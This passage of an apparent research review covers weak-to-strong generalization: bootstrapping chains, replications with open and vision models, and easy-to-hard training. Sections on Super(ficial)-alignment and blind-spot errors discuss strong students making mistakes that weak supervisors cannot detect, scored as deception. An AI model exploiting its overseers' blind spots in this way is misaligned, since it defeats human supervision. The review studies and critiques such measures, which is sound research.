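Bootstrapping trains the final student through a chain of intermediate models, without changing the loss function. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for a still larger one. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models before the final student, with 50,000 new puzzles for each step. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it had stayed almost flat with plain fine-tuning, and the largest students gained the most.

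Chess was a good candidate because its PGR was much higher across narrow gaps than wide ones. The invented figures below compare one big step at a PGR of 5% with three small steps at 40%.

| Training | Supervisor | Ceiling | Student | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 20 | 50 | 21.5 | 28.5 |
| Chain, step 1 | 20 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Chain, step 2 | 24 | 40 | 30.4 | 9.6 |
| Chain, step 3 | 30.4 | 50 | 38.2 | 11.8 |

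The chain loses far less overall, although its shortfall grows at every step. The rule behind the table is

new shortfall = (1 − PGR) × (supervisor's own shortfall + rise in the ceiling)

Each student recovers part of the ability its supervisor lost but loses part of its own additional ability. If PGR stayed at 40% and the ceiling rose by 10 points at each step, the shortfall would level off at 15 points as the chain got longer. If PGR were 0, the shortfall would grow by 10 points at each step.

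So errors accumulate fastest when later steps recover little, and later steps can be expected to recover little because random mistakes tend to disappear in the first step. The mistakes that remain are ones that one pretrained model has already learned from another, and the next model in the family may well learn them too. A PGR measured with a supervisor trained on correct labels could therefore overestimate how much the middle steps of a chain recover.

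In preliminary tests, bootstrapping improved results only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues point out that PGR on these tasks did not fall as the student grew, so there was no advantage in keeping the steps small. The rule above still predicts a very small benefit on reward modelling. Across a gap of 12 points, with a PGR of 10% at every step, a three-step chain would reduce the shortfall from 10.8 points to 9.8, which would be easy to miss.

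### Later tests of stepwise supervision

Two studies from 2024 placed a single intermediate model between the weak supervisor and the final student. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, the intermediate model improved the generalization of the final student, Mistral-7B. It also consistently lowered the researchers' deception score, which measures misbehaviour in cases outside the supervisor's knowledge. The researchers suggest that the intermediate model's knowledge covers some of those cases. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, the intermediate model was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the final student was GPT-4o mini. This limited the loss of accuracy, but the final model was still too degraded for the researchers' purposes.

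A longer chain on chess puzzles shows how much depends on removing bad labels along the way. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, started with a 0.6-billion-parameter model that solved 6.9% of the test puzzles and worked up to one with 14 billion parameters. They ran the chain once with the weak labels as they came and once with a filter. The filter is a small network that reads the supervisor's internal activations and estimates whether each label is correct, and the student trains only on the labels with the highest estimates. These are the percentages of puzzles that the students solved:

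| Supervision | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model directly, no filter | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, no filter | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Smallest model directly, filter | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Chain, filter | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

Without the filter, the chain gained only one point for the largest student. Direct supervision had already recovered about 94% of the gap, far more than in OpenAI's chess results, so there was little left to gain. With the filter, the chain's advantage grew from 1.5 to 4.1 points as the students got larger.

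The filtered students also beat the model trained on correct labels, which usually serves as the ceiling. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the labels on the filtered puzzles with the correct moves, they got almost the same result for the 14-billion-parameter student trained directly, 43.6% compared with 44.1%. So most of the gain must come from which puzzles the filter selects. But training the filter requires correct labels, and in the chess experiment these came from the same kind of puzzle. For problems beyond human ability, a developer would have to train the filter on easier problems and hope that it can still identify bad labels on the harder ones.

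Bao and colleagues found no benefit from chains. They trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, then used it to supervise larger students, either directly or through a chain of intermediate-sized models. The students wrote their own solutions, and training rewarded each word according to the probability the supervisor gave it. All eight chains did worse than direct supervision, and longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones. The longest brought the 14-billion-parameter student to 76.8%, compared with 77.7% for direct supervision.

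These differences are small. With about 6,300 test problems, each score has a sampling error of about half a point, and the chains shared early stages, so the eight results are not independent. The results do rule out a gain like the one on OpenAI's chess puzzles. They also fit the pattern from 2023, because direct supervision here did not get worse as the student grew. With reinforcement learning on the student itself as the ceiling, PGR was about 64% for the 3-billion-parameter student and about 80% for the largest, although the largest had scored roughly 70% before this training.

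After the first step, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.0%, well above the 39.8% of the small model that had trained it. Yet the 3-billion-parameter student reached only 60.4% when supervised by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 61.4% when supervised by the small one. This suggests that the intermediate model's higher score came largely from abilities that a larger model would have anyway. The larger student lacked the skill the small model had gained from reinforcement learning, and Bao and colleagues suspect that each step in the chain passes on less of it.

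## 2024: Repeated tests with open and vision models

OpenAI ran its 2023 experiment on its own models, which outsiders could not retrain. Since then, other groups have repeated it with public language models and image classifiers. Students usually beat their supervisors, as in the original experiment. How recovery changes with the capability gap is less clear, because some tests cover only one gap and others measure something other than PGR.

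### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, to supervise Meta's Llama 3 8B. These models come from different developers and so were trained on different text, whereas OpenAI's supervisors and students were trained on the same text.

EleutherAI set aside four datasets because of near-perfect scores: OpenBookQA (science questions) and three of the ETHICS datasets. The replication therefore provides little evidence about moral judgements. PGR was above 0 on all 21 other datasets. If a student were equally likely to score above or below its supervisor, this would happen about once in two million tries. The datasets are not fully independent (one appears twice, with and without supporting text), but the basic result clearly does not depend on OpenAI's models.

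The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets. EleutherAI's two significance tests gave p-values of .135 for the average improvement and .079 for a test based on ranks, both above the usual threshold of .05. A test that counted only wins would give about .013, so the five losses must have tended to be larger than the wins. A small benefit is roughly what OpenAI's results would predict. EleutherAI estimated where its pair of models would fall on OpenAI's plot, assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters, and the confidence loss had made little difference there either.

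Most of the other changes EleutherAI tried did not help. In one experiment, it had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, for two rounds. In others, it penalised uncertain predictions or trained only on examples the student was unsure about. It also fitted simple classifiers to the strong model's internal activations and used them to answer the questions, replace the weak labels, or discard the labels they disagreed with most. These classifiers did badly on many datasets.

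EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If so, the remaining shortfall would be what the ceiling model learned from its correct labels. But the failure of a few methods is weak evidence that no method would work, and EleutherAI warns that the results may not hold for larger models.

This experiment can't show a trend because it has only one supervisor and one student. A PGR of 0.6 for that pair, for example, would fit a curve that falls from 0.9 as the gap widens, one that rises from 0.3, or one that is about to collapse. The distance between supervisor and ceiling varies across the 21 datasets, but the task changes too, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the gap. Low recovery on a dataset with a wide gap might be due to the gap itself or to supervisor mistakes that are easier to copy on that dataset.

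### More pairs of language models

Goel and colleagues followed EleutherAI's set-up with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks. In the widest of these 12 pairings, the student had only about nine times as many parameters as its supervisor. They analysed the similarity of the models' errors, not the size of the gap.

Two studies from 2025 kept the student fixed and changed the supervisor. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* used the open Pythia models and found that students scored higher under more capable supervisors. With a modified training loss, the students beat their supervisors in 10 of 12 settings. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also found that the same student did better under a stronger supervisor. After long enough training, GPT-2 XL,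 the largest GPT-2 model, fell below the 90.95% accuracy of the smallest. These results agree with OpenAI's, but we can't infer how PGR changed from the higher student scores alone, because the supervisors' scores rose too.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports how much a student improves rather than how much of the performance gap it recovers. A 7-billion-parameter student improved more under a supervisor of its own size than under one with 1.5 billion parameters. The paper also reports that stronger students gain more, because a 7-billion student with a 3-billion supervisor improved more than a 3-billion student with a 1.5-billion supervisor. The first pair has both a larger student and a larger supervisor, so the larger gain could come from the better supervisor.

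A weak supervisor can also help on one test and hurt on another. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) looks at pre-training rather than fine-tuning on a task. In this setting, a student learns to predict text partly from another model's predictions. Every smaller teacher made an 8-billion-parameter student worse at predicting text like its training data, but learning from smaller teachers still improved its predictions on other kinds of text and its accuracy on later tasks.

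### Image classifiers

Vision models take little enough compute to train that researchers can test several capability gaps. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) started from OpenAI's image experiment, in which AlexNet supervises a DINO vision model. They retrained AlexNet's final layer for different numbers of steps, producing supervisors with the same visual features but different accuracies. Each supervised the same DINO model, whose ceiling was about 74%.

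PGR was high when the supervisor's accuracy was close to the ceiling, and it fell monotonically as the supervisor got worse. Liu and Alahi plot this curve without listing its values, but OpenAI's PGR of 41.5% with the original AlexNet gives a sense of the scale. The shortfall from the ceiling must grow quickly as the supervisor gets worse. However, an undertrained supervisor may make different mistakes from a less capable one, so the curve might look different if the supervisors were weaker models.

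In *Vision Superalignment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested five pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. Their scores for students trained only on the supervisor's predictions are enough to calculate PGR and the shortfall. The last column shows how many points the student gained when the researchers added OpenAI's confidence loss.

| Supervisor | Student | Accuracy gap (points) | PGR | Shortfall (points) | Change with confidence loss (points) |
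|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet-V1 | WRN-40-2 | 4.8 | 84% | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | ResNet32×4 | 5.5 | 70% | 1.6 | +0.5 |
| ShuffleNet-V1 | ResNet32×4 | 7.5 | 74% | 2.0 | +0.3 |
| MobileNet-V2 | VGG13 | 8.4 | 63% | 3.1 | +0.4 |
| MobileNet-V2 | ResNet50 | 13.6 | 48% | 7.1 | +1.2 |

The shortfall grows at every step, and much faster than the gap. From the top row to the bottom, the gap almost triples while the shortfall becomes more than nine times as large. Two supervisors each trained two students, and in both cases the stronger student had the lower PGR. This matches OpenAI's results on chess and images but is the opposite of its results on language.

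ResNet32×4, the only student with two supervisors, had a slightly higher PGR under the weaker one. This difference is probably noise, because with 10,000 test images the sampling error on each score is about 0.4 points, or 7 percentage points of PGR when the gap is 5.5 points.

The confidence loss slightly hurt performance at the narrowest gap and helped most at the widest, the same pattern as in OpenAI's tests, even though the models were quite different.

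Unlike OpenAI's students, these classifiers had no pre-training, so they can't have beaten their supervisors by eliciting abilities learned earlier. The PGRs may also be inflated. If the supervisors labelled the same images they had trained on, as is common in distillation, their labels were more accurate than their predictions on the test set.

### Several specialised supervisors

Liu and Alahi also tried to narrow the gap by replacing one general supervisor with several specialists. On ImageNet, they trained two, four or eight supervisors, each responsible for an equal share of the 1,000 categories. A specialist is bound to mislabel an image from outside its categories, so the method has to choose which specialist's label to use.

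After initial training under the general supervisor, the student predicts a label for each image, and the method picks the specialist whose label is closest to that prediction. The student trains on the chosen labels, then repeats the process with narrower specialists. At each stage, the method also discards labels that differ too much from the student's predictions.

If the method had always picked the right specialist, each doubling of the number of specialists would have raised the supervisors' accuracy by more than 5 points. With the student choosing, the gain was about two thirds of that. With eight specialists and label filtering, PGR was more than 15% higher than with a single supervisor. On DomainNet, a dataset of photographs, sketches and other styles of image, six specialists raised PGR by 17% when they gave only a category and by 14% when they gave probabilities.

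Much of this gain probably comes from better labels, which narrow the capability gap, rather than from better recovery across a wide gap. The result is still relevant to human supervision, where developers can consult many experts but can't make any one of them know everything. Liu and Alahi tested the method only on images. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2024) combined several weak language models by training each new one on the words that earlier ones got wrong. This improved students by up to 3.2% on questions from the same dataset, which is a much smaller effect, though it is a gain in performance rather than in PGR.

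### Mistakes the supervisor cannot see

A student's overall score doesn't show whether its supervisor could detect its mistakes. *Super(ficial)-alignment* examines this problem when a weak model teaches a strong one to prefer harmless responses while another source of training teaches it a conflicting goal.

The researchers first train a copy of each model on correct labels. They count a test case as "known" to a model if its copy gives the correct response a probability of at least 0.75. This divides the cases into four areas:

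| | Supervisor knows | Supervisor does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong model knows** | the supervisor could notice a mistake | the supervisor could miss a mistake the student should be able to avoid |
| **Strong model does not know** | the supervisor could notice a mistake | neither model is reliable |

They then train the student on weak harmlessness labels, once without a conflicting goal and once with one. In the explicit version of the conflict, an extra penalty pushes the student further towards the harmful response whenever it already leans that way. In the implicit version, the student also trains on 4,000 correctly labelled comparisons of helpfulness. The conflict tax is the set of test cases that the student gets right without the conflicting goal but wrong with it. The deception score is the share of these in the top right area of the table:

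deception score = (conflict-tax cases that the strong model knows and the supervisor does not) / (all conflict-tax cases)

If the conflicting goal turns 100 correct answers into wrong ones and 40 of them are in that area, the score is 0.4.

With GPT-2 and OPT models as reward models, the scores were all around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. For a given supervisor, the score rose as the student became more capable, and for a given student, it fell as the supervisor improved. The pattern also held when the researchers trained models directly on the supervisor's preferences, without a reward model, and for students as large as Llama 3 70B. Moving the threshold for "known" to 0.70, 0.80 or 0.85 didn't change it.

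With one of the direct preference training methods, students supervised by either of the two smallest GPT-2 models scored below their supervisors. This makes PGR negative if the ceiling is higher than the supervisor, which is worse than anything OpenAI reported for reward modelling.

A higher deception score doesn't necessarily mean more hidden mistakes, because the score is a proportion. If a weaker student loses 100 correct answers, 40 of them in the critical area, and a stronger student loses 50, 30 of them in that area, the score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 even though the number of such mistakes falls from 40 to 30. The critical area also grows as the student improves, because the student knows more. The researchers checked this with GPT-2 XL as the supervisor and found that the score grew faster than the area. They concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

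A simpler explanation is that the student may learn the right answers only weakly where the supervisor lacks knowledge, because the labels are least reliable there. Any conflicting pressure could then change the student's answers. In the paper's example, a user asks how to steal electricity. The supervisor gave the safe response a probability of 0.43, and the strong model trained on correct labels gave it 0.99. The student trained on weak labels gave it only 0.53, which fell to 0.30 once helpfulness was added. The strong model counts as knowing the answer because the copy trained on correct labels gets it right, but the student was close to undecided.

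The researchers also tried training only on labels that were correct and that the supervisor was confident about. The score did not fall, which they took as a sign that students somehow infer what their supervisors don't know. But removing the doubtful labels leaves the student with even less guidance on what its supervisor doesn't know, so a high score would not be surprising. A fairer test of intent would compare cases the student was equally confident about before the conflicting goal was added, and check whether it still loses more correct answers on those its supervisor doesn't know. The score shows where correct answers are lost, but not that the student is tracking what its supervisor doesn't know, or even that its wrong answers are confident.

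### Confident errors in blind spots

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) measures confident errors directly. Its measure is the share of the student's errors that are blind-spot errors, where the student gives the correct response a probability below 0.25 while the supervisor is unsure, with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75.

One study tested a single pair of models, with Llama 3.2 3B supervising Llama 3.1 8B. Each model learned either by fine-tuning on preferred responses or by reinforcement learning from a reward model, which gave four combinations. The two datasets contain people's judgements about which of two responses is safer or less harmful.

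| Supervisor's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

With the same two models and the same data, the share of blind-spot errors ranged from almost none to nearly half, depending on the training method. A study of how these errors change with the gap would therefore need to keep that method fixed. The supervisor's training also mattered. When the student was trained with reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning was the worse choice for the supervisor on one dataset, and fine-tuning was worse on the other.

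Osooli and colleagues found that the variance of the student's confidence had the strongest link with blind-spot errors of the statistics they examined. The rank correlation was 0.929 across the eight settings and 0.893 without the most extreme one. They propose this variance as a possible early warning. However, part of the link may come from how the two quantities are defined, because a student whose confidence stays near 0.5 will have low variance and can't make confident errors.

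A bigger problem is that the students were wrong on 47% to 56% of the 5,000 test cases, about as often as if they had guessed. At least on this test of preference, they had barely learned to tell better responses from worse ones, so the results may not apply to students that beat their supervisors. Osooli and colleagues treat their measure as a way to find risky cases and do not claim that it proves strategic intent.

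### How the studies compare

| Study | Models | Scale of the gap | Gap sizes tested | Trend as the gap widens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Qwen1.5 0.5B → Llama 3 8B | compute, roughly 250-fold | 1 | none measurable |
| Goel and colleagues | 1–3B → 7–9B | parameters | 12 pairs | gains related to similarity of errors instead |
| *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* | Pythia series | supervisor's capability | several | student's accuracy falls |
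| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* | 1.5–7B → 3–7B | parameters | several | smaller gains with a weaker supervisor; unclear for a stronger student |
| Liu and Alahi | AlexNet → DINO | accuracy | several | PGR falls monotonically |
| Guo and colleagues | five pairs of image classifiers | accuracy | 5 | PGR falls, with one small reversal; shortfall grows |
| *Super(ficial)-alignment* | GPT-2, OPT, Mistral and Llama 3 models | capability | several | deception score rises |
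| Osooli and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B → Llama 3.1 8B | parameters | 1 | none measurable |

Weakening the supervisor reduced students' accuracy or improvement in the language studies that tested it, and it lowered PGR in Liu and Alahi's experiment. This is the best independently supported part of Burns and colleagues' results. The declines look gradual, but these experiments would not have shown a sudden failure at wider gaps. EleutherAI's gap is under two and a half orders of magnitude of compute, and the vision experiments don't cover ability gaps like the one between a small language model and GPT-4.

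There is much less evidence about what happens when the student gets stronger. Guo and colleagues tested two students and found that recovery was lower with the stronger one under both supervisors, whereas OpenAI had found that recovery rose with student strength on language tasks. The matter remains unsettled after the later language studies. To settle it, researchers would need to test several increasingly strong students with the same language-model supervisor and training method, and report each student's ceiling.

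## 2024 to 2025: Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

The students described so far learned from labels that were often wrong. Easy-to-hard generalization avoids most of these mistakes by training the student only on easy problems, but the student then gets no direct information about hard ones. It might learn a method that works on both, or a shortcut that works only on easy problems.

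This trade makes sense if labels get worse quickly as problems get harder. Hase and colleagues cite estimates that experts correctly answer 89.8% of questions on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, but at most 72% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. At that rate, experts would mislabel at least 28% of the harder set.

### Supervision gap recovered

Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions. ARC contains science questions from grades 3 to 8, and their selection from MMLU contains high school and college questions in mathematics and science. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8k contains mathematics word problems.

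Six of their seven hardness measures describe a question in human terms: its school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking it requires (from remembering to evaluating), its length, the length of its answer and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is high when four language models of about 7 billion parameters give the correct answer a low probability. For the two length measures and the model-based one, the researchers counted the easiest 30% of questions as easy and the hardest 30% as hard. They chose the cut-offs for the other measures by hand. In GSM8k, for example, an easy problem takes two or three steps and a hard one six to eleven.

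They trained models in three ways. The simplest was to put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They also trained linear probes on the model's internal activations and used QLoRA to fine-tune a small set of added parameters. The probes and QLoRA each used 160 examples. The main comparisons used equal numbers of easy and hard examples.

Supervision gap recovered (SGR) is the share of the benefit of training on hard questions that a model also gets from training on easy ones, measured on hard test questions. In an example from a talk by Hase and colleagues, the untrained model scored 83.1%, easy training brought it to 89.7% and hard training to 89.9%. SGR is therefore 6.6 / 6.8, or 97%, and easy training falls 0.2 points short of hard training.

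The main results are for Llama-2-70B, Meta's largest open model of that generation, when given solved examples in its prompt. The last column shows the published margins of error converted to ranges.

| Questions | What separates easy from hard | Hard test questions | SGR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | school grade | 1,588 | 96% | 86 to 106% |
| ARC | expert rating | 1,588 | 98% | 62 to 134% |
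| ARC | kind of thinking | 1,588 | 100% | 80 to 120% |
| MMLU | high school or college | 603 | 97% | 38 to 156% |
| StrategyQA | reasoning steps | 427 | 72% | −21 to 165% |
| GSM8k | reasoning steps | 333 | 79% | 19 to 139% |

Hase and colleagues summarise these values as 70% to 100%, a range that covers the estimates but not their intervals. Only the interval in the first row rules out a substantial loss. The StrategyQA interval includes zero, so those data don't show that easy training helped. Like PGR, SGR becomes unstable when its denominator is small.

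SGR stayed near 100% as the student grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters. On college questions, it was 109%, 75% and 97% for the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, and easy and hard training never differed by more than 0.4 points. The 75% means that easy training fell short by a quarter of what hard training gained. Since that quarter was at most 0.4 points, hard training itself gained no more than about 1.6 points. In OpenAI's results with weak labels, by contrast, stronger students fell further below their ceilings.

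The ceiling in this comparison is low, however, because it is the same model with ten college questions in its prompt, too few to teach it much college physics. Both kinds of training mainly elicit what the model learned in pre-training, which is how Hase and colleagues interpret their results. They also checked whether the examples merely showed the model the answer format. Prompts with trivially simple questions in the same format gave different results, so format alone was not enough. They could not rule out that some test questions were in the pre-training data, in which case the model could have memorised the answers and would need very little training to produce them.

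Easy labels can also be the more practical choice. When Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, linear probes trained on easy data usually scored higher on hard questions for the same budget. They then assumed that hard labels are wrong twice as often. On MMLU, easy data was the better choice once 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard ones were wrong.

### From third-grade questions to college questions

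Hase and colleagues widened the gap in difficulty by making the training questions easier while still testing on the college questions. Across their whole MMLU selection, Llama-2-70B scored 48.3% without training and 56.8% with ten examples, a gain of 8.5 points. The last column below is based on the assumption that the gain on college questions alone is about the same.

| Training questions | SGR on college questions | Estimated shortfall (points) |
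|---|---|---|
| High school (MMLU) | 97% | 0.3 |
| 8th grade (ARC) | 74% | 2.2 |
| 3rd grade (ARC) | 57% | 3.7 |

The decline is gradual, and training on third-grade science questions still gives more than half the benefit of training on college questions. Ai2, the institute where Hase and colleagues did much of this work, says another model, Mixtral-8x7B, did almost as well on college questions when trained on third-grade questions as when trained on college ones. This result is compatible with an SGR near 57% if training adds only a few points in total.

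Two things weaken the evidence for a trend. The sampling error on 603 questions is about 2 points per score, so the difference between 8th and 3rd grade could be noise, although testing on the same questions each time removes some of that error. The largest drop, from 97% to 74%, coincides with a switch in training questions from MMLU to ARC, which differ in subject and style as well as difficulty. Hase and colleagues say only that performance "may begin to decline" when the gap is large enough.

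When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the effect of training difficulty depended on the kind of question. Training on easy, medium or hard ARC questions gave scores within 0.2 points of each other on the hard ones. On GSM8k, where problems take several steps, the three training levels gave scores between 23.7% and 28.2%.

### Reward models trained on easy mathematics

In all of these tests, the student has to answer the hard questions itself. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a second model on easy problems to evaluate the student's solutions to hard ones. They used MATH, a set of competition problems in five difficulty levels, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy. For levels 4 and 5, the models were given the questions during training but no solutions or answers.

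The reasoning was that evaluating a solution is easier than producing one. To solve a hard problem, a student model has to put together a long chain of steps, perhaps in a combination it has never seen. An evaluator can judge each step separately, and many of the steps, such as expanding a bracket or substituting a value, also occur in easy problems. The evaluator can also be useful when the student rarely succeeds. If a student solves a hard problem on 5% of its attempts, 64 independent attempts will include at least one correct solution about 96% of the time, and the evaluator then only has to recognise it.

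Sun and colleagues built their evaluators as reward models that score individual steps, the final answer or both. The students were the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a mathematics model. Without an evaluator, students trained only on easy solutions scored 0.8 to 3.2 points lower on the full test than those trained on solutions from all five levels. The 34-billion-parameter model had the largest drop, but with 500 test problems the sampling error on each score is about 2 points, so this doesn't show that the drop grows with student size.

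The evaluators worked well for choosing among many solutions. Weighted voting adds up the reward model's scores for all the solutions that reach the same final answer, then picks the answer with the highest total. It always beat simple majority voting, with larger gains on hard problems than on easy ones. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter student reached 52.5% on the full test. Even a 7-billion-parameter evaluator improved the larger student's results. Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators carry over to hard problems better than generators do, but the comparison is indirect because majority voting leaves more room for improvement on hard problems.

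They then used the evaluators as the reward in reinforcement learning. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy with one solution per problem. PRM800K and MetaMath are collections of worked solutions.

| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, fine-tuning on easy solutions | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| then reinforcement learning on easy problems | 42.0 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
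| or on all problems, with the evaluator | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| MetaMath, fine-tuning on easy solutions | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| then reinforcement learning on easy problems | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| or on all problems, with the evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

The final score of 34.0% is higher than the 33.0% of the best earlier model, which was trained on problems at every level. Sun and colleagues present this as evidence that easy supervision can help with hard problems, but almost all of the improvement came on easy ones. The percentages imply a test with 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones, so reinforcement learning with the evaluator added 23 correct easy answers and 3 correct hard ones with MetaMath, and 41 easy and 7 hard with PRM800K. In each case, adding hard problems and the evaluator to training on easy problems produced only two more correct hard answers.

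With another training method, iterative direct preference optimisation, training on all the problems lowered accuracy on hard ones from 14.9% to 10.7%, while training on easy problems alone raised it to 16.0%. Using an imperfect evaluator to choose among finished solutions seems safer than training a student model to score well on it.

Sun and colleagues did not report SGR or PGR because students trained on easy problems sometimes beat those trained on everything. A MetaMath student fine-tuned on all five levels solved 13.7% of the hard problems, while one fine-tuned only on the easy levels solved 14.9%. In such cases, training that includes hard problems does not set a ceiling on performance, so there is no gap to recover.

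A test on programming problems gave clearer gains. Code Llama 34B and its evaluator were trained only on introductory problems. Choosing the best of 16 programs, rather than taking a single one, raised the share of fully correct solutions from 21% to 30% on introductory problems, from 6% to 10.7% on interview problems and from 1% to 3% on competition problems. The improvement carried over to the harder problems, but it shrank in percentage points at each level and amounted to two extra solutions on the 100 competition problems.

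### Ten levels of difficulty, rated by models

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) challenged these optimistic results. They suspected that human ideas of difficulty had hidden the problem, so they estimated difficulty entirely from how language models performed.

Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, from nothing but a record of right and wrong answers. Kordi and colleagues took their test-takers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results, which gave them between 4,354 and 5,870 models per dataset. In the one-parameter version, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

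P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

The probability depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, and it is 50% when the two are equal. The table shows this probability for two invented models.

| | Difficulty −1 | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 1 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Model with ability 3 | 98% | 88% | 50% |

In practice, the software works backwards from the observed answers to find the abilities and difficulties that best explain them, so a question that only the strongest models get right receives a high β. The order of the questions hardly changed when Kordi and colleagues used a random quarter of the models. More complicated versions of the formula, which also allow for guessing or careless errors, behaved worse. One placed questions that no model had answered correctly near the middle of the scale.

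Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each of six datasets by β and divided them into ten equal bins, from bin 0 (easiest) to bin 9 (hardest). The datasets were ARC, GSM8k, MATH, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BBH (varied reasoning tasks) and MuSR (puzzles based on long stories). The students were seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions. The researchers fine-tuned each student on one bin at a time, tested it on the other nine, and compared each score with the student's score on the same bin before fine-tuning.

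Training on one bin helped most on neighbouring bins. The benefit shrank with distance, and at large distances accuracy often fell below that of the untrained student. On MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did well on easy bins after training on bin 0, but its results deteriorated quickly from bin 5 upwards. On BBH, students trained on the hardest questions also got worse at easy ones.

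ARC and GSM8k don't fit this description. On ARC, training changed almost nothing, whichever bins the researchers used. On GSM8k, the Qwen students improved moderately across levels of difficulty, but the Llama students mostly didn't. Students of all sizes showed broadly similar patterns, so using a stronger student did not prevent the effect, at least up to 14 billion parameters.

Many of the individual comparisons are also imprecise. MuSR has 756 questions, or about 76 per bin, so the sampling error in each bin can be nearly 6 points. MMLU-Pro has about 1,200 per bin, so its decline is the most trustworthy.

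### Why the studies disagree

Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to how earlier studies measured difficulty. They found that questions from each grade were spread almost evenly over the ten bins of model-rated difficulty. A third-grade question about a push on a rolling ball was in bin 9, and an eighth-grade question about dams was in bin 0. If human and model difficulty were completely unrelated, questions that humans consider easy or hard would be equally hard for the student, and an SGR near 100% would be unsurprising.

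This explains only some of the difference. Hase and colleagues found that models generally scored lower on questions that humans find harder, and they reported similar SGR with their model-based measure of difficulty. According to Kordi and colleagues, the difficulty ratings in *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) came from models chosen to match human judgements, yet students still did best when training and test problems were similarly difficult.

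Human difficulty is arguably the measure that matters for supervision, because it determines which labels people can provide. If a problem is hard for people but easy for the student, the student may need only a few correct labels on other problems. The model-rated bins correspond to a less favorable case, in which people can label only problems that are also easy for the student.

Kordi and colleagues also point out that earlier studies used two or three levels of difficulty, so they might have compared only neighbouring levels. That can't be right for some of Hase and colleagues' measures, which involved training on the easiest 30% of questions and testing on the hardest 30%. The average distance was 70 percentile points, or seven of Kordi and colleagues' bins. Ten bins make the shape of the decline easier to see, but a difference that large should have appeared in a two-way split.

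MATH is an exception in the opposite direction. Kordi and colleagues used only its level 5 problems, so even their bin 0 contains only problems that Sun and colleagues classed as hard.

The choice of baseline probably matters more. Hase and colleagues mostly started from a base model, which may have the knowledge but not understand what the prompt is asking for. On GSM8k, Llama-2-70B went from 4.8% to 56.2% with eight solved examples. Kordi and colleagues' students had already learned to answer questions, so they had less to gain from training and more to lose. These invented scores on hard problems show what follows:

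| Student | Untrained | Easy training | Hard training | SGR | Change from untrained | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5 | 45 | 55 | 80% | +40 | 10 |
| Instruction-trained model | 60 | 57 | 62 | −150% | −3 | 5 |

Measured by SGR, easy training works well for the first student and very badly for the second, although the second has the smaller shortfall. Kordi and colleagues did not report results for a student trained and tested on separate questions from the same bin, which would have provided a ceiling. Their results therefore show when fine-tuning hurts, but not how much of the benefit of training on hard questions is missing.

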